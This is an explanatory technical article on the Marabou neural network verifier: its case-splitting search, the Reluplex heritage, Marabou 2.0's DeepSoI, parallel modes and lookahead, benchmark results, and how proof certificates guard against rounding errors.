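# Marabou: a formal verifier for neural networks

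## What Marabou does and how the 2019 version worked

Marabou is an open-source neural network verifier. A user gives it a trained network and a property that should hold over a range of inputs, for instance that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is flying straight at the plane. Marabou either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or returns an input that violates it. Testing can also find such an input, but it cannot prove the property, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

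Thirteen researchers from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem released Marabou in 2019, and *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Much of its logic comes from Reluplex, a verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in a 2017 paper of the same name. All five of them later worked on Marabou. The program has changed a good deal since 2019, and Wu, Isac and colleagues warn in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) that the original description no longer accurately describes what the tool can do. Marabou still answers the same kind of question, however, and its basic method is still a search over cases.

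### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs. The constraints usually describe unwanted behaviour. Isac (2026), one of the developers, states this formally in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*: given a network N, a condition φ on the input and a desired condition ψ on the output, is there an x for which φ(x) holds and ψ(N(x)) fails? If there is, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x is a counterexample to the property. If there is none, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

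Many of the early experiments use ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes and need less than three megabytes. Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for five possible advisories, and the lowest score marks the best one. One property is that the score for "clear of conflict" should be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The matching query is whether the score can be above 1,500 under the same conditions on distance and speed. Robustness queries have the same form. The input constraints allow small changes to a given image, and the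 output constraint is that some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

To give such a query to a solver, one has to write the network as constraints. A neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies an activation function to the result. The weighted sum is a linear equation, which is easy to handle. The activation function in this early work is mostly ReLU, max(0, x), which outputs 0 for a negative input (the neuron is inactive) and passes any other input through unchanged (the neuron is active). Katz, Barrett and colleagues give every neuron two variables, b for the value that enters the ReLU and f for the value that leaves it. Linear equations then connect each b to the f's of the previous layer, and the only non-linear constraints are of the form f = ReLU(b). Marabou uses the same format. Isac writes it as a matrix equation A·V = 0 over the vector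 V of all variables, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a list of activation constraints. This format doesn't require a solver to start from the inputs, so it can start from the output and work backwards.

Here is a network small enough to do by hand, with one input x between −1 and 1:

```
b1 = x       f1 = ReLU(b1)
b2 = −x      f2 = ReLU(b2)
y  = f1 + f2
```

Can y be at least 1.5? A person can quickly see that it cannot, because the network computes the absolute value of x. (Katz, Barrett and colleagues use the same network as their running example and describe its output as always identical to its input, which is true for the range they query, 0 to 1, but not for negative inputs.) A solver has only the constraints to work with. Interval arithmetic puts f1 and f2 each between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2, which leaves the question open. Dropping the two ReLU constraints and solving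 the linear part also leaves it open, because x = 0 with f1 = f2 = 1 satisfies every equation and bound and gives y = 2. That solution violates both ReLUs, since ReLU(0) is 0. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that the two neurons cannot be large at the same time.

A case split shows this by replacing the query with one sub-query for each linear segment of a chosen neuron, here f1. If f1 is active, then x ≥ 0 and f1 = x. Then −x ≤ 0, so f2 = 0 and y = x ≤ 1. If f1 is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and f1 = 0, so y = f2 = −x ≤ 1. In both cases y stays below 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT, and there is no need to split on f2.

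### Why the problem is hard

Once every ReLU has a fixed segment, the remaining constraints are all linear, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for solving them. The hard part is choosing the segments, because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these, but probably not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argue that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would yield one for them all. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of q is 1 − q, and a clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1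 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The output neuron adds up the n clauses, and the query requires the total to be n. Any input that satisfies the query is a solution of the formula, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accept the conclusion but find two flaws in the proof. The first is in the encoding. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs an extra piece that keeps each input close to 0 or 1. The 2017 version computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the sum to be between 0 and ε. This allows an input of 0.5, for which the sum is 0. Raising the lower bound to ε/2 would exclude it. The second flaw is in the argument that the problem is in NP. The 2017 proof relies on guessing an input and running the network on it, but doesn't show that a suitable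 input has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the linear segment of each neuron and use linear programming for the rest. This also gives the missing size bound and extends the result from ReLU to all piecewise-linear activation functions, which are those made of finitely many linear segments.

Two of their other results help explain what makes verification hard. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise-linear neurons is bounded. A verifier can therefore hope to save time by reducing the number of neurons it has to split.

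### How Reluplex put splitting off

Reluplex builds on simplex, the standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. In the version it uses, every variable has a current value and two bounds. The equations always hold, but values may temporarily fall outside their bounds. At each step the algorithm moves an out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds, which changes the variables that depend on it and may push some of them out of bounds. Only variables on the right-hand side of the equations can be changed directly, so a step often begins with a pivot, which rewrites an equation to bring the chosen variable to that side. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to compensate, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT.

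Reluplex likewise lets a neuron's variables b and f temporarily violate the constraint f = ReLU(b). Once all values are within bounds, the algorithm picks a pair that violates its constraint and repairs it, either by setting b to the value of f or by setting f to ReLU(b). The repair may push another variable out of bounds, in which case simplex corrects it and the process repeats. This lazy approach avoids case splits on ReLUs that never need repair.

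In the paper's example, the query for the absolute-value network is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. All values start at 0. Because y is too low, Marabou raises it to 0.5, and raises f1 to 0.5 as well to keep y = f1 + f2 true. Now f1 doesn't match b1, which is still 0, so Marabou raises b1 to 0.5, and x changes to 0.5 with it. This changes b2 to −0.5, for which f2 = 0 is already correct. Every constraint now holds, so Marabou returns SAT with x = 0.5, without splitting.

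Repairs can also repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex splits on a ReLU once it has repaired the same pair five times, a limit chosen by trial. The experiments in *Reluplex* suggest that delaying splits is effective. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, bound tightening (deducing narrower lower and upper limits for a neuron's value) had often settled all the others. *Reluplex* also compares the method with the optimiser Gurobi and four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours each. SMT solvers combine a search over cases with a specialised solver to decide whether logical constraints over, for example, real numbers can all hold at once. Reluplex answered all eight queries, Gurobi three, Yices and MathSat two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none.

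Eight queries on two networks are weak evidence for a ranking. Gurobi's logs are more useful, since they show that it finished quickly whenever it needed no case splits and ran out of time whenever it needed them. Reluplex was also slow. It took about four and a half days of computing to prove the "clear of conflict" property above for 41 of the 45 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

### What changed in 2019

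Marabou is a rewrite of Reluplex from scratch. Reluplex handles only ReLU, but Marabou's procedure is designed to work with any piecewise-linear activation function, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. However, Wu and colleagues note that the first version came with only ReLU and maximum, so users had to add any other function they needed.

Reluplex had passed its linear constraints to GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver, but Marabou has its own simplex core. Katz, Huang and colleagues explain that repeatedly translating queries into GLPK and reading back the results had come to limit speed. A standard solver also tends to set variables to their upper or lower bounds, while a ReLU may need a value in between. They hoped that having their own core would eventually let them solve the linear and non-linear constraints together, but they acknowledge that the two remained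 largely separate in the 2019 version.

The rewrite also added network-level reasoning, which uses the order of the layers to tighten bounds. Reluplex tightened bounds one constraint at a time, which loses the connections between neurons. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an input x between 0 and 1 that feeds one neuron computing 2x and another computing −x. Their sum is x, so it stays between 0 and 1, but adding the two separate ranges gives −1 to 2. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, carries the formula in x forward instead of only the range, and Marabou adopted this technique as symbolic bound tightening. It doesn't help at first on the absolute-value network, because x can be positive or negative, so no single linear formula describes ReLU(x) and the bound falls back to the range from 0 to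 1. Once x is restricted to non-negative values, the formula gives y = x.

Marabou also added a divide-and-conquer mode, which cuts the input region into smaller regions and can check them in parallel. Users could enter a query through the C++ interface, as a network file in the NNet text format, as a TensorFlow model, or from Python.

### The main loop

Marabou's engine repeats the following steps, each time using the first one that applies:

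1. If it has had to fix some piecewise-linear constraint more than a set number of times, it performs a case split on that constraint.
2. If the problem has become unsatisfiable, for example because some variable's lower bound now exceeds its upper bound, it undoes a previous case split. If there is no split to undo, it returns UNSAT.
3. If the current values violate a linear constraint, it performs a simplex step.
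4. If they violate a piecewise-linear constraint, it tries to fix that constraint.
5. Otherwise all constraints hold, and it returns SAT.

Because step 3 comes before step 4, Marabou handles the activation functions only after it has found a solution to the linear part. It tightens bounds between these steps, using various heuristics to determine when.

None of these steps mentions ReLU. Each piecewise-linear constraint is an object in the program, and the engine deals with it through a common interface, of which Katz, Huang and colleagues single out four methods:

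- `satisfied()` reports whether the current values meet the constraint. For y = ReLU(x), the values x = 3 and y = 3 do, while x = −5 and y = 3 do not.
- `getPossibleFixes()` proposes changes that would repair a violation. For x = −5 and y = 3 it might propose setting x to 3 or setting y to 0.
- `getCaseSplits()` returns a list of linear cases that together are equivalent to the constraint. For y = max(x1, x2) the cases are "y = x1 and x1 ≥ x2" and "y = x2 and x2 ≥ x1".
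- `getEntailedTightenings()` returns any narrower bounds that follow from the present ones. If x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7, then y = ReLU(x) implies y ≤ 5.

A run on the query y ≥ 1.5 could go as follows. The tightening method caps f1 and f2 at 1. Simplex looks for values with y ≥ 1.5 and arrives at, say, x = 0 and f1 = f2 = 1. Step 4 finds that f1 should be 0 and corrects it. Now y is only 1, so step 3 applies. Since f2 is already at its cap, simplex raises f1 to 0.5, which breaks the ReLU again. This repeats until the count for f1 reaches the limit and step 1 splits on it. In the active case the bounds give y ≤ 1, but the query requires at least 1.5, so step 2 abandons the case and tries the inactive one. That case ends in the same contradiction, no split remains to undo, and Marabou returns UNSAT.

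### Why the answers should be correct

A verifier is sound if its definite answers are correct, and complete if it always reaches one given enough time. Katz, Huang and colleagues state that Marabou is both, and that the proof is a straightforward extension of the one for its predecessor in the appendix of *Reluplex*.

Marabou returns SAT only when its current values satisfy all the current constraints. Pivots rewrite the equations in an equivalent form, and bounds only get narrower during the search, so those values also satisfy the original query.

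Marabou never reports UNSAT for a query that has a solution s. Bound tightening cannot exclude s, because it only draws consequences from constraints that s satisfies. When Marabou splits a constraint into cases, s satisfies at least one of them, since the cases together are equivalent to the original constraint. The branch for that case never closes, because s satisfies all of its constraints and so they cannot contradict each other.

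Marabou is complete because its search takes finitely many steps. It can repair a violated constraint only a limited number of times before splitting on it, which makes the constraint linear for the rest of that branch. There are finitely many constraints, each with finitely many segments, so the search tree is finite. Simplex also finishes in finitely many steps if it chooses its variables by a suitable rule. In the worst case, Marabou splits on every constraint and solves one linear problem for each combination of segments.

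One step of the 2017 proof needs correcting. The split there only sets a bound of b to 0, so f can still differ from b in the active case. The active case must also include the equation f = b, and the inactive case f = 0. Marabou's case splits include such equations explicitly, as the example with the maximum shows.

The count also explains why Marabou is restricted to piecewise-linear functions. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), is curved, so no finite list of linear cases is equivalent to it, and `getCaseSplits()` would have nothing to return. The whole argument assumes exact arithmetic, but the software rounds its numbers.

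### The 2019 evaluation

Katz, Huang and colleagues timed Marabou against Reluplex, Planet and ReluVal, with four cores and a limit of one hour per query. Marabou ran in its divide-and-conquer mode. The queries came from three families: 180 from ACAS Xu, 500 from CollisionDetection and 81 from TwinStream. Planet, which Ehlers presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), adds a linear approximation of the whole network to a search over cases. The CollisionDetection queries also come from Ehlers's work. ReluVal looked like the strongest rival, because Wang and colleagues had found it 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. It computes symbolic bounds and bisects the input range until the bounds are tight enough to answer the query, without using an SMT solver.

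Marabou was generally faster than Planet across all three families. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that it was also generally faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, and that it verified every ACAS Xu query within an hour. The developers give a figure of two hours in their own text, but for a separate experiment with up to 64 cores. The lead over Reluplex is hard to attribute to any one change, because the new simplex core, the symbolic bounds and the divide-and-conquer mode on four cores were all introduced together.

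ReluVal, however, was generally faster than Marabou on the ACAS Xu queries when both ran on four cores, though Marabou was faster on some of them. The gap narrowed as the number of cores grew, and with 64 cores Marabou was faster on average. Marabou solved every query within the two-hour limit, and so did ReluVal, except for a few on which it crashed. The developers could not run ReluVal on the other two families because of technical difficulties.

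Katz, Huang and colleagues attribute ReluVal's lead on four cores to its network-level reasoning and conclude that Marabou needed more of it. This is plausible, since in the absolute-value network, at least, everything follows once the bounds are good enough. But they report no run with the symbolic bounds switched off, so the explanation remains a conjecture. They also don't explain why extra cores helped Marabou more. That result is a little surprising, because Wang and colleagues had presented easy parallelism as an advantage of ReluVal over solver-based tools. The ACAS Xu networks' small input size may also matter. They have only five inputs, and splitting a five-dimensional region is very effective, so the 64-core result may not carry over to image classifiers with hundreds of inputs.

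## How Marabou 2.0 searches, handles other activation functions and runs in parallel

Version 2.0 first simplifies the query. It then tightens bounds using the structure of the whole network and looks for a counterexample with a procedure called DeepSoI. If that is inconclusive, it makes a case split and repeats both steps.

### Preprocessing

In the 2019 version, choosing the active case of a ReLU added the equation f = b to the query. The simplex core keeps its equations in a table called the tableau, and a new equation forces it to recompute the tableau from scratch. Marabou 2.0 instead adds an auxiliary variable a for each ReLU before the search begins, along with the equation a = f − b and the bounds a ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0. The active case is then a ≤ 0, which forces a to be 0 and so f to equal b. The inactive case is f ≤ 0. Marabou can now make or undo a split by changing a bound, which barely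 affects the tableau.

Wu and colleagues describe this construction for the maximum function in *Marabou 2.0*. They found that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by over 50%. Avoiding them also saves a lot of memory, because Marabou no longer stores a copy of the tableau at each split.

Preprocessing also passes bounds back and forth through all the constraints, which can fix some ReLUs as active or inactive before the search starts. The first version did this too, but a better data structure makes this step about 60 times faster. Finally, Marabou merges variables that must be equal and removes those that are constant.

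### Bounds from the whole network

The symbolic bounds of 2019 fell back to a plain range for any ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. The default analysis in version 2.0, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, keeps a linear formula in this case too. Suppose b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU over this range is a bent line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the straight line between those two points lies above it. This gives the upper bound

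f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

In the absolute-value network, b1 = x and b2 = −x both lie between −1 and 1, so f1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. When Marabou adds these bounds, x cancels and the result is y ≤ 1. Marabou therefore proves the query y ≥ 1.5 UNSAT without the repairs and the split that the 2019 procedure needed.

In a deeper network, the analysis bounds each neuron with an upper and a lower line, then substitutes these lines back, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Marabou repeats the analysis at every new search state, since a split narrows the ranges and brings the lines closer to the true function. Users don't have to supply the layers, because Marabou tries to infer them from the constraints. If it can't, it skips this kind of reasoning.

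Marabou 2.0 offers six other analyses. Interval propagation and the older symbolic propagation are the simplest. Two more compute bounds by solving linear programs or mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Forward-backward analysis also carries information from the output back towards the input. Iterative propagation temporarily fixes a ReLU to one segment and runs the solver briefly. If the result is UNSAT, the ReLU must be on its other segment. The last four analyses need an external linear programming solver.

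### DeepSoI

Bounds alone cannot answer every query. Suppose we want to know whether y can be at least 0.75. It can, for example at x = 0.75. Marabou relaxes each ReLU to the triangle given by f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and the upper line described above, then solves the resulting linear problem. One solution is x = 0 with f1 = f2 = 0.375, which violates both ReLUs. Reluplex would repair one of them, but could get stuck in a cycle. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepSoI, which stays inside the relaxation and tries to reduce the total violation.

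The violation of one ReLU is min(f − b, f), where f − b is the error if the neuron is active and f is the error if it is inactive. Inside the triangle neither error can be negative, and the smaller one is 0 exactly when f = ReLU(b). The cost function adds up the violations of all ReLUs, so any solution of the relaxation with cost 0 is a real counterexample.

Simplex cannot minimise this sum directly because of the minimum in each term. It can do so once DeepSoI has chosen either f − b or f for every ReLU, since the cost is then linear. With n ReLUs there are 2^n such choices, and DeepSoI searches through them at random:

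1. It starts with the choice that matches the current solution and minimises the resulting cost.
2. It picks a ReLU at random, switches its term and minimises again.
3. It always accepts the switch if the cost falls. If the cost rises by d, it accepts with probability exp(−βd), which lets it escape from choices that are only locally best.
4. It returns SAT if the cost reaches 0, and gives up after a set number of rejected switches.

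The experiments used β = 10, so a switch that raises the cost by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance. In the example, x = 0 counts as active for both neurons, and the cost is (f1 − x) + (f2 + x) = y, which cannot go below 0.75. Switching the second term changes the cost to f1 − x + f2 = y − x. This cost has a minimum of 0, for example at x = f1 = 0.75 and f2 = 0, which is a counterexample.

If DeepSoI stops without an answer, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the highest pseudo-impact, a score based on the switches DeepSoI tried. Each ReLU's score starts at 0. Whenever DeepSoI tries switching that ReLU's term, the new score is the average of the old score and the change in cost, so recent changes count most. The scores are unreliable early on, so Marabou uses a fixed rule for the first few splits instead.

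Wu and colleagues tested these methods on 990 robustness queries about 11 image networks, with one thread and an hour per query. A baseline that used only the relaxation and splitting solved 463. Adding DeepSoI with the same splitting rule raised this to 711, and choosing splits by pseudo-impact raised it to 730. Every run started from the same DeepPoly bounds, so most of the gain must come from the cost function. ERAN, another verifier that runs on CPUs, solved 663. It solved more queries than DeepSoI at time limits under about 30 seconds, and the queries DeepSoI gained over it were mostly satisfiable.

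DeepSoI also finds counterexamples missed by AutoAttack, a strong attack that looks for small image changes that fool a classifier. Starting from AutoAttack's results on 120 cases, DeepSoI found a smaller change in 53% of them. These changes were 26% smaller on average.

The baselines did not include the old Reluplex procedure, however, and the main runs used the commercial solver Gurobi for the linear problems instead of Marabou's own simplex engine. But *Marabou 2.0* says that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex, and Marabou now uses DeepSoI by default.

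### Functions other than ReLU

Marabou 2.0 has a complete procedure for ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping and any constraint that the user writes as a list of linear alternatives, all of which can be split into linear cases. For sigmoid, tanh, softmax and bilinear constraints (products of two variables), which can't be split this way, Marabou can still tighten bounds and solve a linear relaxation. An UNSAT answer remains sound because the relaxation allows everything the real function does. But the query may stay unanswered when the relaxation has a solution that the network doesn't.

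For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou can also use incremental linearization, which adds linear constraints only where the relaxation proves too loose. Suppose the solver returns b = −2 and f = 0.05 for a sigmoid neuron. The true value at −2 is about 0.119, so this point lies below the curve. For negative b the sigmoid curves upwards and lies above all its tangents, so f ≥ 0.119 + 0.105(b + 2) holds for every b ≤ 0. Over that range, adding this constraint excludes the returned point but no point on the curve. Excluding a point above the curve takes two straight lines that meet the curve at b = −2, one for each side. The solver then runs again with the added constraints. This process is not guaranteed to end, since a curve can always be approximated more closely.

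This is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which solves a simplified problem and makes it more precise whenever the solution doesn't hold for the original problem. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) apply the same idea in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, but they simplify the network instead of the activation function. Their program wraps Marabou and gives it a smaller network to verify.

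The smaller network N′ must never have a lower output than the original N, so that if N′ cannot exceed a limit c, neither can N. To ensure this, Elboher and colleagues first sort the hidden neurons by whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative, and by whether raising their value raises or lowers the final output. They divide any neuron of mixed type into copies, which can make the network up to four times larger. They can then merge any two neurons of the same type in the same layer, leaving as few as four per layer. If Marabou finds a counterexample in N′, the program checks it on N. If the counterexample does not hold for N, the program separates some merged neurons and repeats the query.

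On ACAS Xu, this method made Marabou significantly faster in most cases, and a small version of the network was usually enough to determine whether the property held. The comparison used the 2019 version of Marabou, so it doesn't show how much merging would help version 2.0.

### Running in parallel

The 2019 divide-and-conquer mode keeps a queue of queries, each with a time limit. If a query times out, Marabou splits its input region into k parts and adds each part to the queue as a new query with a limit m times as long. The 2019 experiments used k = 4, m = 1.5 and a first limit of 5 seconds, so the parts of a query that timed out at 5 seconds got 7.5 seconds each. The original query is SAT if any part is SAT, and UNSAT if every part is UNSAT.

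Cutting the input region works poorly when there are many inputs, because narrowing one pixel of an image fixes the phase of very few ReLUs. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) therefore generalised the method to split-and-conquer, which can also divide a query by splitting ReLUs. The two halves should be about equally hard, or one processor will finish early while the other does most of the work. To estimate this balance quickly, they use a ReLU's polarity, (l + u)/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input. Polarity is 0 for a range from −1 to 1 and 0.8 for a range from −1 to 9. Marabou picks the ReLU with polarity closest to 0 among the first 5% of undecided ReLUs, because early neurons affect more of the network.

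They tested 680 queries with a limit of one hour. Sequential Marabou used one core and the parallel versions used eight:

| Method | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Splitting inputs | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Splitting ReLUs | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Best combination | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |

TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, and MNIST networks recognise handwritten digits. On both, splitting the inputs was worse than not splitting them, even with eight times as many cores. The good 64-core result on ACAS Xu in 2019 therefore did not carry over to these image networks. The best combination splits inputs on ACAS Xu and ReLUs elsewhere. It also starts with iterative propagation and uses polarity to decide which segment of a ReLU to try first.

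Wu and colleagues also ran five of the hardest unsatisfiable ACAS Xu queries on up to 1,000 cloud workers. The running time fell steadily up to more than a hundred workers, and levelled off only once it reached a few minutes.

By default, Marabou 2.0 splits inputs only if there are at most ten. It also has a portfolio mode, in which every processor works on the full query with a different random seed. This can help because DeepSoI is random, so one run may find a counterexample much sooner than another. In the optional Gurobi mode, Marabou tightens the bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP. The 2022 experiments suggest that this mode is useful for some networks. Gurobi on its own solved fewer of the 990 queries than DeepSoI (673 against 730) and did much worse on one of the taxiing networks (40 against 71), but it did better on the smallest MNIST network (77 against 70).

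### Version 2.0 against an early version

To measure the overall improvement, Wu and colleagues ran Marabou 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications: loops in robot navigation, haze in traffic-sign images, patterns of active neurons, and explanations of a classifier's decisions. Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour, and neither version used an external solver.

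Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. One robot query took 1,763 seconds with the early version and half a second with 2.0, but another slowed from 0.4 seconds to 36. Both were satisfiable, and the time to solve such queries depends heavily on how soon the search happens to reach a counterexample.

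The early version already had symbolic bounds, so this is a fair test of the later work as a whole. It doesn't show how much DeepSoI, the DeepPoly analysis or the new preprocessing each contributed.

### Choosing splits by looking ahead

A bad split near the top of the search tree slows Marabou down, because it then has to do much of the same work in both halves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Marabou that spends more time choosing these early splits. It selects ten promising ReLUs, simulates a split on each, and then simulates another in each half, counting how many other ReLUs the splits settle. A split that settles p ReLUs in one half and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). This favours balanced splits, so 5 and 5 score 2.3, while 9 and 1 score 0.8. Marabou does this for the top five levels of the tree and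 then returns to a rule that takes less computation.

The simulations can also produce facts that hold for the whole query. For example, if a ReLU is inactive in both halves of a simulated split, it is inactive throughout.

Davis and colleagues tried lookahead with two rules that take less computation, pseudo-impact and BaBSR. BaBSR estimates the benefit of a split from a simple relaxation. Each query had a 30-minute limit. NAP consists of queries about patterns of active neurons, and NN4Sys consists of queries about networks used in computer systems. The MNIST rows list the number of layers and the neurons per layer.

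| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Lookahead helps most on NAP with BaBSR, where it solves 57% more queries. Across all benchmarks it solves only 2 to 3% more, and on the wider MNIST networks it makes little difference. Changing the paper's "depth" setting from 5 to 4 or 6 lowers the number of NAP queries solved from 47 to 36. Lookahead helps mainly on hard queries. It cut the time for one NN4Sys query from 538 seconds to 66, but increased the time for an easy NAP query from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

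### Learning facts about pairs of neurons

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) use similar simulations to collect facts rather than to choose splits. Before the search, Marabou fixes each undecided ReLU first to one segment and then to the other, and does a quick round of bound tightening each time. If a segment is impossible, the ReLU must be on the other one. If a segment forces a second ReLU onto a particular segment, Marabou records the implication. For example, if f1 is active in the absolute-value network, then x ≥ 0, so f2 is inactive.

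Marabou gives these facts to a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false logic, which can reject a combination of segments without any arithmetic. The facts also shorten learned conflicts, which are sets of segments that cannot occur together. Marabou learns these conflicts with PICID, a clause-learning method based on Marabou's proofs. For example, if neurons 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be active, and neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is, then neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be active. This shorter conflict rules out more of the search. Marabou repeats the simulations when it establishes new facts about the whole query.

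Davis and Wu compared this with Marabou using PICID alone, allowing 20 minutes per query. The number of UNSAT answers rose from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on MNIST, and from 242 to 266 on SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks. SAT answers barely changed on the first two, but fell from 596 to 575 on SafeNLP, cancelling most of the gain. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to chance, because the new facts change the search order and may delay the branch with the counterexample. That is plausible, but they don't test it by repeating the runs with other orders.

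### Reusing conflicts between queries

Many uses of a verifier require a series of similar queries. For example, to find how much an image can change before a classifier makes a mistake, a user queries the same network with larger and smaller limits on the change. Marabou normally starts each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends it to keep the conflicts it has learned from one query to the next.

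This is sound if the new query is a refinement of the old one, meaning that it uses the same network and its input and output regions lie within the old ones. A combination of segments that no input in the larger region can produce is also impossible in the smaller region, but the reverse doesn't hold. A query about changes of up to 0.03 can therefore use conflicts from a query about changes of up to 0.05, but not from one about changes of up to 0.01.

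Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on three tasks. The first was to find the largest safe change to each of 1,000 MNIST images. Reuse made Marabou 1.35 times faster on average and raised the number of images solved in time from 160 to 185. The second was to verify a spacecraft docking controller by repeatedly splitting the input region, so that each part is a refinement of the region it came from. Reuse made Marabou 1.92 times faster over 491 queries. The third was to find a minimal set of pixels that guarantees a traffic-sign classifier's decision. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. On those images, reuse reduced the average set from 849 pixels to 844, although Marabou reached small sets sooner.

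## How Marabou's answers are checked for errors

A SAT answer is easy to check because it comes with an input, and anyone can run the network on that input. An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and by default Marabou gives the user nothing to check it with. This is a problem because people who want to show that a network is safe need UNSAT answers they can trust.

The version of Marabou in VNN-COMP, the annual competition of neural network verifiers, wrongly answered UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists, for some queries about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. Marabou had passed these queries to Gurobi. Counterexamples from elsewhere exposed the error, since a single one is enough to refute an UNSAT answer. Without a known counterexample, the same error could have gone unnoticed.

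### How rounding can cause a wrong answer

The argument that Marabou is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but Marabou uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In double precision, the usual format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, so computing (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0 instead of 1. Simplex repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another, so small errors can build up.

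Suppose we ask whether the output y of the absolute-value network can be at least 1. It can, at x = 1 and x = −1. But if rounding lowers the computed upper limit on y to slightly below 1, the limits on y contradict each other, so a verifier would abandon both branches and wrongly return UNSAT. Solvers usually ignore differences below some tolerance, but accumulated rounding errors can exceed it.

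Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause wrong answers. Marabou is a large and complex library, so proving that its code has no mistakes would be close to infeasible. Instead, the developers have made Marabou support each UNSAT answer with evidence that a much simpler program can check.

### Proof certificates

Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to write a proof certificate for each UNSAT answer (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). The certificate is a tree that mirrors the search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf records why its case is impossible.

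The leaves rely on Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, the equations can always be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to get one equation that the bounds alone rule out. A leaf therefore only needs to store these multipliers, which form a Farkas vector.

For example, take the query of whether y can be at least 1.5 in the absolute-value network. Preprocessing has already limited f1 and f2 to at most 1. After a split on f1, the active case has these equations:

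```
b1 − x = 0
b2 + x = 0
y − f1 − f2 = 0
f1 − b1 = 0        (because f1 is active)
```

The Farkas vector (1, 0, 1, 1) adds the first, third and fourth equations, which gives y − f2 − x = 0. In this case f2 is 0, y is at least 1.5 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5 and cannot equal 0. In the inactive case f1 is 0, and the third equation is enough on its own because its left side, y − f1 − f2, is at least 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5.

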